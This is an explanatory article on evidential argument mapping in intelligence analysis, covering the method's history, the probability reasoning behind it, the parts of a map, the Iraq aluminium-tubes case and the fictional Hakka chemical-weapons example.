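# Evidential argument mapping: hypotheses, sub-hypotheses and evidence as a tree

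## What an argument map is and why analysts use one

An evidential argument map is a diagram that an analyst draws to work out which answer to a question is most likely and to show other people why. Her evidence is usually incomplete and contradictory, and little of it comes from sources she can fully trust. She still has to give a judgment that somebody may act on, and be able to defend it.

A *hypothesis* is a claim proposed as an answer to the analyst's question. *Evidence* is any information that counts for or against a hypothesis. An *argument* is the chain of reasoning from the evidence to the hypothesis, and an *assumption* is a claim the analyst relies on without evidence for it. An *argument map* shows all of these as boxes joined by lines, so a reader can see which claims support or oppose which others.

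*Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a program built at George Mason University for intelligence analysts, teaches the method with a fictional apocalyptic sect called Hakka. In a small version of the map, the top box holds the hypothesis "Hakka has chemical weapons". A line joins it to a box below, "Hakka develops chemical weapons", and three lines run from there to simpler claims, or sub-hypotheses: Hakka has the expertise, the production materials and the funds. The expertise box has one item of evidence under it, a report from a previously accurate source that a member of the sect holds a bachelor's degree in chemistry. Nobody has reported on the sect's money, so the analyst assumes from similar groups that it is likely to have the funds, and marks that box as an assumption. The materials box has nothing under it yet.

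Even from this much, the analyst can see that her case depends on one report and one assumption, and that she should look for information about materials next. She can also see two different doubts about the report. The source may be wrong about the degree, and a person with a chemistry degree may lack the expertise in question.

### Where the method comes from

The English logician Richard Whately suggested in *Elements of Logic* (1826) that students draw arguments as trees. Few people did, possibly because a long argument meant writing out the same claims repeatedly. In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial as numbered propositions connected by lines of inference. Lawyers had largely forgotten his charts by the 1960s. Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) gave teachers of reasoning another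 diagram, which included the general rule that justifies the step from facts to conclusion. Schum (1999) remarks in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* that Toulmin covered much of the same ground as Wigmore without knowing of his work.

David Schum connected Wigmore's ideas to intelligence analysis. He began studying many-step inference in the 1960s and found little help in statistics or philosophy. He then turned to law, where opposing lawyers have every reason to look for flaws in each other's evidence, and there he found Wigmore's work. In 1987 he published a work on evidence for intelligence analysts, and the Co-Arg team at George Mason built their system on it.

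Software made argument maps less tedious to draw and revise. In the 1990s Tim van Gelder and colleagues began writing programs that let the user type each claim in full inside its box, then move or edit it. Rationale and bCisive later replaced their first program, Reason!Able. By 2013 there were more than sixty programs for drawing arguments.

### Why intelligence agencies took up structured techniques

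Two failures pushed American agencies towards methods of this kind. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in an October 2002 estimate they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and held biological and chemical weapons, claims that nobody could confirm after the invasion.

Lengbeyer's *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community* (2014) reviews the findings of the WMD Commission, the official inquiry that reported on the intelligence failure on Iraq in 2005. The commissioners blamed the analysts' methods, not laziness or stupidity. They found finished intelligence that was "loosely reasoned, ill-supported, and poorly communicated", and too many reports that obscured how far their conclusions rested on assumptions. They recommended that analysts flag their premises, partly to help policymakers and partly because writing an assumption down may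 make an analyst notice it.

In the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, Congress had already told the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies, to make sure that they carried out "red-team" analysis, which means deliberately arguing an alternative case. The act also ordered regular reviews of finished reports to check, among other things, whether analysts had expressed uncertainty properly and had kept intelligence apart from their own assumptions. Neither provision names a *structured analytic technique*, a set procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning explicit, though some accounts credit the act with making such techniques compulsory. Argument mapping is one example, and so is the better-known Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which sets evidence against rival hypotheses in a matrix.

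According to researchers at the National Intelligence University, the Director's office put the act's demands into practice in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, dates from 2015 and has since had technical amendments. Several of its nine tradecraft standards could almost serve as a specification for an argument map, though it does not require analysts to draw one. Analysts must distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it, explain what follows if it proves wrong, and assess plausible alternatives.

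The same directive fixes the words in which analysts express probability. They may choose either of two sets of terms.

| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
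| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Before the directive, Sherman Kent had argued inside the CIA, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, for using a few odds expressions consistently. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA article. ODNI's scale is a compromise between words and percentages. Its bands are uneven, and "likely" covers both a claim at 56% and one at 79%. Boicu and colleagues split that band for their own program, so in the Hakka example "likely" means 55–70% and "more than likely" means 70–80%. ODNI also separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns how good the basis for the judgment is. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

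Analysts can adopt standards without reasoning well. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that tradecraft can become a performance for the bureaucracy. The scale is also incomplete, because an analyst who puts one of its words on every box of a tree needs a rule for combining them into a word for the top box, and the directive doesn't contain one.

### The probability needed to read a map

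The oldest candidate for such a rule is ordinary probability theory. The figures below are invented. Let H be the hypothesis that Hakka has chemical weapons. Before a report comes in, the analyst gives H a probability, called the *prior*. Suppose it is 20%, written P(H) = 0.2.

An informant now reports that Hakka keeps a guarded warehouse (report E). The analyst estimates that the probability of such a report would be 0.6 if H were true. This is a *conditional probability*, written P(E | H) and read "the probability of E given H". She estimates that the probability would be 0.2 if H were false, since many harmless groups guard their property.

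The *product rule* gives the probability that two things are both true by multiplying the probability of one by the probability of the other given that the first is true.

P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

P(not-H and E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

The report therefore arrives with probability 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28, and H is true in 0.12 of that 0.28. So P(H | E), the probability of the weapons given the report, is 0.12 / 0.28, or about 43%. This number is easy to confuse with P(E | H), which was 60%.

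Dividing the first product by the second gives *Bayes' rule* in its odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the last fraction. This fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the new odds are 3 to 4, which is 43% again. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the report. The prior matters too. If the analyst had started at 1%, the same report would have raised her estimate only to about 3%.

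Suppose a landlord now reports that Hakka has stopped admitting visitors. This report, F, has a probability of 0.5 if H is true and 0.25 if H is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. We can multiply the odds by this ratio only if E and F are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether H is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(E and F | H) = P(E | H) × P(F | H), and the same must hold given not-H. The odds are then 1/4 × 3 × 2, or 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60%.

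Conditionally independent reports can still be correlated. In this example, hearing about the warehouse should raise the analyst's expectation of the landlord's report from 30% to about 36%, only because the weapons have become more probable. The reports stop being conditionally independent when something other than H connects them. For example, a harmless sect might have hired guards and shut its doors after a burglary last year. Suppose that, if H is false, learning about the guards raises the probability of closed doors from 0.25 to 0.5, while under H it stays at 0.5. The landlord's report then has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who already knows about the guards, and the correct probability of H is 43%, not 60%.

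Schum spent much of his career studying likelihood ratios for different patterns of evidence. He found that conventional probability captures the subtleties of these patterns mainly through conditional dependence. He also found that a large change in one input sometimes hardly moved the ratio, while a minute change sometimes moved it drastically. Not everyone accepts that analysts should reason this way at all. Schum, Gheorghe Tecuci and two colleagues cover four systems of probability in their 2016 textbook *Intelligence Analysis*. They see severe limitations in the Bayesian system and give most of their attention to a mixture of two others, in which analysts state probabilities in words.

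### The case for mapping

People who recommend argument maps usually claim that mapping makes the structure of reasoning explicit, that practice with maps improves a person's reasoning, that reports built with maps are better argued, and that conclusions reached with them are more accurate. They often make these four claims together, but each needs its own evidence because any one could be true while another is false.

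The claim that maps make an argument's structure explicit is the easiest to accept. Cogent, the part of the George Mason system in which analysts build the formal argument, produces a diagram that links every conclusion to its evidence, intermediate steps and assumptions, according to *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019). Lengbeyer maps an argument from the Iraq case, which concludes that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Its premises are that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and that these suited centrifuges for enriching uranium but not conventional rockets. The map shows that the argument also needs the premises that the tubes had no other use and that Iraq would use them for whatever suited them best. Lengbeyer then adds an objection that the Commission had found, that several countries, including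 Iraq, had already used that kind of aluminium in conventional rockets. Readers can trace on the map how this objection weakens each step up to the conclusion.

Lengbeyer's map shows the flaw clearly, but he drew it years later with the Commission's report in hand. A map drawn in 2002 might not have led anyone to find the flaw, and he says himself that the tool depends on the skill of whoever uses it. He also points out that one text allows several reasonable maps. Schum, Tecuci and their co-authors go further and hold that no uniquely correct argument from evidence to hypothesis exists. For them, the benefit of mapping is that it exposes the reasoning, so a colleague can object to a particular step or propose a different route from the same fact to the opposite conclusion. They concede that most policymakers will want only a short account, but say that an analyst who has built the full argument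 can tell a story anchored in evidence and answer awkward questions about it.

The claim about skill is that mapping trains reasoning, so a student could draw maps for a term and still reason better after giving them up. Around 2010, analysts at American intelligence agencies received one or two weeks of training in critical thinking, compared with one or two years for a foreign language, so the agencies had a practical interest in this. Ordinary university courses in critical thinking had shown disappointing gains. Courses with a lot of mapping practice looked more promising, and the agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid for a trial course run from the University of Melbourne.

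One reason to map an argument is to write a better-argued report. In 2017 IARPA launched the CREATE programme to develop and test systems for improving analytic reasoning, including Co-Arg. Boicu and colleagues want Co-Arg's reports to give the conclusion with its probability, the main arguments for and against it, the justification for the assumptions, and the missing information that might change the answer. A reader can grade a report on all of this, whoever wrote it, without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

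The claim that argument maps make analysts' conclusions more accurate matters most to anyone acting on the report. It is also the hardest to test, because the tester must know the right answer. A well-structured map can still rest on a false premise, and a percentage at the top of a tidy tree may persuade people more than it should. Agencies adopted most structured techniques because they looked sensible, with little testing of whether analysts who used them were right more often.

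## The parts of a map: claims, reasons, co-premises and objections

A misplaced box in an argument map changes what the evidence seems to support, which can mislead the analyst who drew it. Teachers of mapping therefore define a map's parts fairly precisely.

Each box holds one *claim*, a complete sentence that a person could accept or deny. "Hakka has the funds for chemical weapons" is a claim, but "Hakka's money" and "Does Hakka have money?" are not. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder (2021), in *Studies in Critical Thinking*, add that a box should contain no reasoning. If an analyst writes "Hakka has the funds because a rich member supports it" in one box, a colleague who accepts both claims but doubts that one is a reason for the other has nowhere to attach the doubt. The analyst should put each claim in its own box and let the line between them stand for "because".

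A *reason* is a set of claims that work together to support another claim, and each claim in the set is a *premise*. The same claim can be a premise in one place and a conclusion in another. For example, "Hakka has the expertise" is the conclusion of an argument from the report about the chemistry degree, and a premise for the claim above it, that Hakka develops chemical weapons. The claim at the top is only a conclusion. Teachers call it the *contention*, and analysts usually call it the hypothesis.

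### Co-premises and independent reasons

In the small Hakka map, the three boxes under "Hakka develops chemical weapons", for expertise, materials and funds, make up one reason. They are *co-premises*, claims that support the conclusion only when taken together. If the analyst finds that the sect has no money, she loses that reason, however good her evidence on expertise and materials. In the Rationale program, the user encloses co-premises in one coloured area with one line up to the conclusion, so that readers don't mistake them for separate reasons.

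Now suppose she puts two reports directly under "Hakka has chemical weapons": the informant's report of a guarded warehouse, and the landlord's report that the sect has stopped admitting visitors. These are *independent reasons*, because each gives some support without the other. If the informant made up the warehouse, the landlord's report still supports the claim.

To tell separate reasons from co-premises, Davies and colleagues have students imagine that one claim is false or missing and ask whether the conclusion could still follow from the rest. Their example argues for a holiday in Rome on the grounds that Rome is beautiful, that a trip there would allow a visit to some relatives, and that the family really needs to visit them. The beauty of Rome is a reason by itself. The need to see the relatives supports going to Rome only if the trip makes the visit possible, so those two claims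 belong to one reason. Davies and colleagues admit that the test isn't perfectly clear-cut, since the chance to visit relatives has some appeal even if nobody needs to see them.

An analyst who maps co-premises as independent reasons will think her case survives the loss of one of them when it doesn't. If she maps independent reasons as co-premises, she will throw out a good case because of one bad report. Losing a reason is also not evidence against the conclusion. According to Davies and colleagues, students often count the outrageous mistakes on each side of a debate and decide that the side with more is wrong, though that side may also have the one decisive reason.

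Reasons that are "independent" on a map need not be conditionally independent. The warehouse and the closed doors remain separate reasons on the map even if last year's burglary explains both, and the layout does not show that connection.

Woods (2011), in *Diagramming Objections to Independent Premises*, points out another ambiguity. Someone who wants a dog because it will protect the house and be fun for the children may mean that either reason is enough, or that the two add up to enough. The usual diagram, with one arrow for each reason, looks the same in both cases. Woods suggests an arrow with a split tail when the reader can't tell which is meant. A single intelligence report rarely settles a question, so an analyst will usually mean that her reasons add up, and she has to explain how they do.

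### Finding the premises that nobody stated

Most arguments leave out a premise, often because it seems too obvious to mention. ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 2*, a lesson for users of Rationale, starts from the principle that every reason has at least two co-premises. It then gives two checks for finding the unstated ones.

- **The Rabbit Rule:** every significant term in the conclusion must also appear in one of the premises. The name comes from the conjuror's trick, since nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat unless someone has put it there.
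- **The Holding Hands Rule:** every significant term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise of the same reason.

The premises of the Hakka reason are that Hakka has the expertise that chemical weapons require, that it has the materials they require, and that it has the funds they require. The conclusion is that Hakka develops chemical weapons. "Hakka" and "chemical weapons" pass the Rabbit Rule, but "develops" appears in no premise, so an unstated premise must contain it. "Expertise", "materials" and "funds" each appear in only one premise and not in the conclusion, so the unstated premise must contain them too. The simplest such premise is "If Hakka has the expertise, materials and funds that chemical weapons require, it develops them."

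Once the analyst has written this down, she can see that it is doubtful, because plenty of chemical companies have all three and develop no weapons. Her map covers whether the sect could develop weapons but not whether it wants to, so she should look for evidence of its intentions.

The rules can be checked mechanically, but they don't settle which premise to write. She could also have written that *any sect* with the expertise, materials and funds develops chemical weapons. This is a much bolder claim, and because it introduces the word "sect", she would need another premise that Hakka is a sect. ReasoningLab also warns that following the rules doesn't make an argument good. The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) use the example of someone who thinks it fine to miss lectures because lots of students do. The Rabbit Rule leads to the premise that whatever lots of students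 do is fine, which few people would accept once they saw it.

Some hidden premises are too trivial to include. Austhink's *Rationale Exercises* (2007), from the company that developed the Rationale software, advises users to show only the co-premises that improve or clarify the map. This is sensible advice for keeping maps readable, but a premise that the user leaves out as trivial may be the one that makes the argument fail.

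### Objections

Woods distinguishes objections by what they attack. Suppose an analyst argues that Hakka has chemical weapons because it keeps a guarded warehouse. One colleague replies that the informant who reported the warehouse has never been to the town. This is a *premise objection*, a reason to doubt that the warehouse exists. Another makes an *inference objection* by replying that many harmless groups guard their warehouses. He accepts that this one is guarded but denies that this shows much. A third reports that inspectors searched every building the sect owns and found no weapons. She does not dispute the warehouse report, but offers a separate argument that the conclusion is false.

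These objections have different consequences. If the informant lied, or if the guards are not evidence, the analyst loses one reason and may still have others. If the inspectors are right, she has to weigh their search against all her reasons for the claim.

ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 5* teaches that an inference objection is an objection to an unstated premise. Some people argue, for example, that the Apollo landings were filmed in a studio, because the American flag moves in the footage and the Moon has no air. The standard answer is that vibrations travelling through the pole moved the flag. This denies the unstated premise that only air could have moved the flag, but not the two stated premises, so the mapper should write the unstated premise in a box and attach the objection to it.

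Woods sees a drawback in this method. When mapping another person's argument, the mapper has to guess which connecting premise the speaker had in mind, and a wrong guess can rule out a better version of the argument. Woods prefers to draw the objection as an arrow pointing at the line of inference. The risk of a wrong guess is smaller for an analyst mapping her own reasoning, and writing out the premise gives her a sentence she can test.

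An objection to an objection is a *rebuttal*. If the analyst shows that the informant lived in the town for a year, she answers the first colleague's objection and can use the warehouse report as evidence again, but the report is no stronger than it was before he objected.

### The aluminium tubes, step by step

Lengbeyer's map of the argument that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme uses all of these parts. The short passage he starts from mentions Iraq's defiance of the world. It also gives two reasons to think that the aluminium tubes suit centrifuges but not conventional rockets: their metal and their tight tolerances (how closely they must match the specified dimensions).

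He drops the remark about defiance, which has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true, and puts "Iraq is trying to buy the tubes" under the conclusion. Nothing yet connects the tubes with nuclear weapons, so he adds the unstated premise that Iraq will use the tubes for nuclear weapons. He first supports this with the claim that the tubes suit centrifuges. But their suitability is little reason to think that Iraq will use them for that purpose. So he adds the stronger claim that Iraq *will* use the tubes for centrifuges, and moves the claim about suitability down a level to support it. He works out the rest of the map by the same kind of questioning. Its main branch is below, with the passage's unstated premises in italics.

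| Claim | Premises offered for it |
|---|---|
| Iraq has restarted its nuclear weapons programme | Iraq is trying to buy the tubes; *it will use them for nuclear weapons* |
| Iraq will use the tubes for nuclear weapons | *Iraq will use the tubes for centrifuges*; centrifuges can make highly enriched uranium; *such uranium can go into nuclear weapons* |
| Iraq will use the tubes for centrifuges | The tubes suit centrifuges; they do not suit conventional rockets; *they have no other use*; *Iraq will use them for what they suit* |
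| The tubes do not suit conventional rockets | Reason from the metal: the tubes are of a certain aluminium, which does not suit rockets. Reason from the tolerances: these are tighter than rockets need; *Iraq would not ask for tighter tolerances than it needed* |

The claim about rockets has two independent reasons under it, and every other claim in the table has one. The WMD Commission's discovery that Iraq had already used this aluminium in rockets defeats the reason from the metal. It doesn't affect the reason from the tolerances, but the Commission had also learned that Iraq had copied an Italian rocket, and a country that copies a design may ask for tolerances it doesn't need. Little is then left to support the claim that the tubes do not suit rockets. That claim is a co-premise, so the reason it belongs to fails, the claim about centrifuges loses its support, and each claim above that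 is weakened in turn, up to the top of the map.

Lengbeyer doesn't claim to have found every gap. The premises about uranium have the same fault he corrected in the premises about the tubes. They concern what centrifuges and uranium can do, but the argument needs to establish what Iraq would do with them.

The two word-matching rules would have missed a premise that Lengbeyer found: that the tubes had no other use. Without it, the claim about centrifuges rests on two premises: the tubes suit centrifuges, and Iraq will use the tubes for something they suit. Every significant word in the conclusion appears in a premise, and "suit" appears in both premises, so the argument passes both rules. It is still a bad argument, because the tubes may suit rockets as well. Lengbeyer found the missing premise by asking whether the claims below supported the claim above.

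The finished map can't show whether Iraq had restarted its programme. Lengbeyer says he examined only a small part of what the agencies had to consider, and the failure of one argument doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. The map also can't show what the analysts were thinking. They may have assumed only that the tubes suited centrifuges better than any other purpose, and that Iraq would choose the best use. On that reading, a critic would have to show that the tubes suited rockets equally well, which is harder than showing that they could be used for rockets.

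A map of this kind also can't show an objection that weakens a reason without defeating it. Even if the tubes suited both purposes, a country with a nuclear programme might be slightly more likely to want them than a country without one. The purchase would then still be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio a little above 1, but on the map the whole line of support fails.

Lengbeyer also admits that his demonstration doesn't compare mapping with its strongest competitors. One is the numbered list, which philosophers often use to write out an argument, noting beside each conclusion the lines it follows from. Such a list can contain the same sentences as a map. Lengbeyer expects maps to work better, but describes his reasons as armchair speculation.

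### Toulmin's six components

Stephen Toulmin built his diagram around the questions that a challenger might ask. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Toulmin's best-known example, in which a speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. The challenger asks what the claim is based on, and the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. This is the *datum*, which later writers often call the grounds. The challenger then asks how this fact supports the claim, and the speaker gives a *warrant*, the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If the challenger doubts the rule, the speaker cites the nationality laws as its *backing*. Since the rule has exceptions, the speaker should claim only that Harry is "presumably" British, and this word is the *qualifier*. The exceptions make up the *rebuttal*. For instance, Harry's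 parents may have been foreigners, or he may have become an American.

| Toulmin's component | In the example | In a claim-and-reason map |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The contention |
| Datum | Harry was born in Bermuda | A premise |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | A co-premise |
| Backing | The nationality laws | A reason under that co-premise |
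| Qualifier | "Presumably" | No box of its own |
| Rebuttal | Unless his parents were foreigners, and so on | An inference objection |

Toulmin uses "rebuttal" to mean an exception, while users of Rationale mean an objection to an objection.

Toulmin's layout handles exceptions better than a claim-and-reason map. In his view, Harry's birth in Bermuda is enough to establish a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not foreigners only protects that presumption. A claim-and-reason map that showed both facts would probably make them co-premises, as if the speaker had to establish both before concluding anything. Analysts often reason from presumptions they haven't fully checked, and they need a way to mark them.

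Hitchcock (2002) argues in *Toulmin's Warrants* that a warrant is a rule permitting the step from premises to conclusion, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a hidden premise. People who search for *the* missing premise assume that there is only one. Hitchcock considers the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it might concern anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than some legal thing, or marijuana alone, and nothing in the argument settles which. He would ask whether we have good grounds to accept any of these rules. That question is also more useful to an analyst checking her own work, because she cares more about whether her step is justified than about what she silently assumed.

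Some critics say that people can't tell data from warrants in practice. Hitchcock tried to do so in a random sample of 50 arguments from books in a university library, and had no difficulty with 49. But he is an expert, and he judged his own results. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004), volunteers filled in Toulmin's components for the same article, and one found a single ground while another found 22.

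A mapper can get much of the benefit of Toulmin's model by writing "generally" into a co-premise. She then has to weaken the conclusion to match, and neither argument mapping nor Toulmin's model has a rule for how much.

### Johansson's criticisms

In *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis* (2024), the philosopher Linda Johansson compared intelligence analysts' textbooks with philosophers' accounts of mapping and found the textbooks imprecise. They variously call the top box a hypothesis, a tentative judgment or a conclusion. Randolph Pherson and Richards Heuer, in a widely used textbook, leave it unclear whether "assumptions" means premises that support other boxes. They also write that an objection without a rebuttal suggests a flaw in the argument, and Johansson can't tell whether they mean the whole argument or one box. More seriously, they call the argument worthless if "the reason"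 can be rebutted, which is wrong whenever another independent reason remains.

These are faults in the textbooks, and the Rationale tutorials show that exact definitions are possible. Software may also help, because a program can't process a box unless someone has defined its type. *Argumentation in the intelligence domain* (Visser, Zografistou and colleagues, 2024) discusses a machine-readable format for reasoning about hypotheses with evidence, which is one way to force such decisions. Still, the Rationale definitions were written for students of everyday prose, and analysts need some types of their own, such as an item of evidence with a source.

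Johansson also insists that the top claim must be the one the tree argues for and must not support anything else in the tree, or the analyst ends up with two trees tangled together. She would draw a separate tree for each hypothesis, after using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses or Bayesian methods to find the hypotheses worth mapping. The rule about the top claim is hard to dispute, and Critical Thinking Skills BV's *Argument Mapping* (2013), a short guide to Rationale, also allows an argument only one contention. The advice to choose hypotheses before mapping is weaker, because an analyst who maps only the hypothesis that ranked highest will probably build a case for it just when she is least likely to change her mind. The analyst could map the serious rivals too and still keep the clarity Johansson wants. Johansson would also prefer to keep hypotheses out of the lower boxes, but a sub-hypothesis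 does no harm there if it only supports the claim above it.

Her most serious complaint is about putting a probability on every box in a map. The boxes may hold established facts, value judgments, or tentative judgments such as "the missing item was probably stolen", and she thinks only some of these can sensibly have a probability. If the analyst puts a number on every box anyway, the figure at the top may mislead, and a result of 32% is no more reliable than the numbers that went into it. The worry also applies to ratings in words. Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Mapper*, describe a program that automatically calculates the support for the top hypothesis from the analyst's ratings, which run from "no support" to "very high". Johansson suggests asking whether each belief is justified, for example by a source's record, but doesn't say when a belief counts as justified in intelligence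 work.

Much of this can be answered. An established fact can have a probability close to 100%, and value judgments mostly don't belong in a tree about whether a sect has weapons. Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel, whom Johansson cites, argue that a writer can make a numerical probability as exact or as vague as she intends, so an unsure analyst can write 30–60%. American analysts also have to say how likely their final judgment is. An analyst who refuses to grade the boxes below it still has to guess how likely it is, and nobody can check how she did so.

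The complaint is partly right, because different boxes need different kinds of number. The number on "Hakka has the funds" is the probability that the claim is true. For the hidden premise that Hakka develops weapons if it has the expertise, materials and funds, the analyst needs a conditional probability. For the landlord's report, she needs the two probabilities that make up a likelihood ratio. A program that treats all of these as the same kind of number can give a wrong figure for the top box, even if she chose each one carefully.

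## Breaking a hypothesis into sub-hypotheses

An analyst can put three kinds of sub-hypothesis under a hypothesis. Requirements must all be true for the hypothesis to be true. Alternatives are different ways the hypothesis could be true, so any one of them is enough. Indicators make the hypothesis more probable but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A single map often contains all three, joined by lines that look alike.

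### What a prosecutor has to prove

Lawyers get some of their sub-hypotheses from the law. Wigmore called the claim at the top of his charts the *ultimate probandum*, from the Latin for a thing to be proved, and the claims directly below it the *penultimate probanda*. In Schum's example of first-degree murder, the prosecutor must prove that somebody killed the victim, that the defendant did it, that he intended to, and that he formed the intention beforehand. The law defines the crime by these four claims, so each is necessary and together they are sufficient.

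Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane charted a real case this way. In 1921 a Massachusetts court convicted two anarchists, Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, of murdering a payroll guard. Historians still argue about whether they were guilty. The charge was felony murder, a killing in the course of another serious crime, so the prosecution didn't have to prove premeditation. It had to prove that someone killed the guard, that this happened during a robbery of the payroll he was carrying, and that Sacco intentionally shot him with Vanzetti's help. Kadane and Schum placed 395 items of evidence under these three claims. They judged that 164 bore directly on one of the claims and that the other 231 were *ancillary*, bearing on the strength of other evidence.

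The defence disputed only the claim about Sacco and Vanzetti, and the law did not specify how to break that claim down further. The prosecutors chose to argue from witnesses who identified the men, from the guns and bullets, and from the men's behaviour when the police arrested them, which the prosecutors took as a sign of guilt. A different team might have chosen other lines of argument.

An analyst has to choose her own sub-hypotheses, starting at the top of her tree. A prosecutor doesn't, because the law lists the elements of each charge, and proving all of them proves the charge. Schum calls this structure an "inferential luxury" and knows of nothing like it in science, medicine, history or intelligence analysis. An analyst could prove every claim she has put under "Hakka has chemical weapons" and still be wrong, because she picked the wrong claims.

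### Tests for the three kinds

Engineers have a notation for requirements and alternatives. A *fault tree* breaks a system failure, such as an explosion or a pump that doesn't start, into the events that could cause it. In the University of Nottingham's lecture slides *Fault Tree Analysis*, the event above an AND gate occurs if all the events below the gate occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. Requirements therefore belong under an AND gate and alternatives under an OR gate. Neither gate suits an indicator, since a guarded warehouse isn't a way of having weapons, and a sect can have weapons without one.

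To test a set of requirements, the analyst assumes they all hold and tries to describe a situation in which the hypothesis is still false. If she can, the set is not jointly sufficient. She should also try to imagine the hypothesis being true while one requirement fails. If she can do so easily, that claim isn't a requirement.

Alternatives need to cover every way the hypothesis could be true, or the analyst will underestimate its probability. They should also exclude one another, or she has to allow for the overlap when she adds up their probabilities. The same two tests apply to a list of rival answers to a question. Boicu and colleagues describe a team trying to explain why a canister is missing from a company's store. One member suggests that it was stolen, misplaced or lost. Another removes an overlap by dropping "lost", which the other answers already cover, and fills a gap by adding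 that the canister may be in use on a company project without anybody having checked it out. The list still isn't exhaustive, since the inventory could be wrong and the canister might never have existed.

For each indicator, the analyst asks whether it would also appear if the hypothesis were false. This is an informal use of the likelihood ratio. The more easily the indicator would appear anyway, the weaker the evidence, as with the guarded warehouse and the aluminium tubes.

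| Kind of sub-hypothesis | Example | Test | If it turns out false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Hakka has the production materials | Are the requirements jointly sufficient, and is each one necessary? | The hypothesis fails, or at least this way of its being true |
| Alternative | Somebody sold Hakka the weapons | Do the alternatives exclude one another and cover every possibility? | The other alternatives remain |
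| Indicator | Hakka keeps a guarded warehouse | Would it also appear if the hypothesis were false? | The hypothesis becomes somewhat less probable |

### The Hakka tree

Boicu and colleagues present development as one way to prove that Hakka has chemical weapons, so the box "Hakka develops chemical weapons" is an alternative, though it is the only one in their small map. The three boxes below it are requirements. Under the expertise box, they recommend putting the fact that Hakka has a member with a bachelor's degree in chemistry in its own box, with the source's report of that fact beneath it. This extra step, which the simplest version of the map leaves out, separates doubt about the source from doubt about how much a chemistry degree proves.

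Here is the tree with some additions in italics, which come from applying the tests.

- Hakka has chemical weapons
  - Alternative: Hakka develops chemical weapons
    - Requirement: Hakka has the expertise
      - Indicator: Hakka has a member with a bachelor's degree in chemistry
        - Evidence: the report of a source who has been accurate before
    - Requirement: Hakka has the production materials (no evidence yet)
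    - Requirement: Hakka has the funds (an assumption)
    - *Requirement: Hakka wants such weapons*
    - *Requirement: Hakka has succeeded in making them*
  - *Alternative: Hakka got the weapons from somebody else*
  - *Indicator: Hakka keeps a guarded warehouse*

The test of joint sufficiency produced two of the additions. A sect with expertise, materials and money may not want weapons, a gap the word-matching rules also revealed. It may also want them but fail to make any. The word "develops" makes this second gap easy to miss, because a sect can be developing weapons without having any.

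The tests also cast doubt on the box about funds in the original tree, because a sect could develop weapons with no funds of its own if a foreign sponsor supplied everything it needed. The analyst can reword the box as "Hakka has the funds or a sponsor", or keep the original and accept that the tree covers only sects that fund their own weapons. Either is defensible as long as she is aware of the choice.

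The method has no fixed rule for when to stop branching. Tecuci and colleagues (2013), describing an earlier program from the same university, break a hypothesis into simpler and simpler ones until the analyst can say what she would expect to observe if the simplest were true. "Hakka has the production materials" may be simple enough if she can think of a purchase or delivery that somebody would have noticed. Otherwise she should divide it again. This works down from the hypothesis to evidence she can look for. An analyst who works upward from a report she already has must also consider other explanations for it, and show at each step that hers is more likely.

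### What happens when an analyst confuses the kinds

Suppose the analyst treats the alternatives as requirements. For Hakka to have chemical weapons, it must then have developed them *and* got them from somebody else, which is much less likely than either by itself. Few people would make this mistake with both alternatives in front of them, but it is easier to make when the tree has only one, as the original Hakka tree does. If she shows that the sect has no production materials, she may report that Hakka has no chemical weapons when she has only shown that it didn't make them.

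Treating requirements as alternatives produces false alarms, because any group that has a chemist or money would count as able to make weapons.

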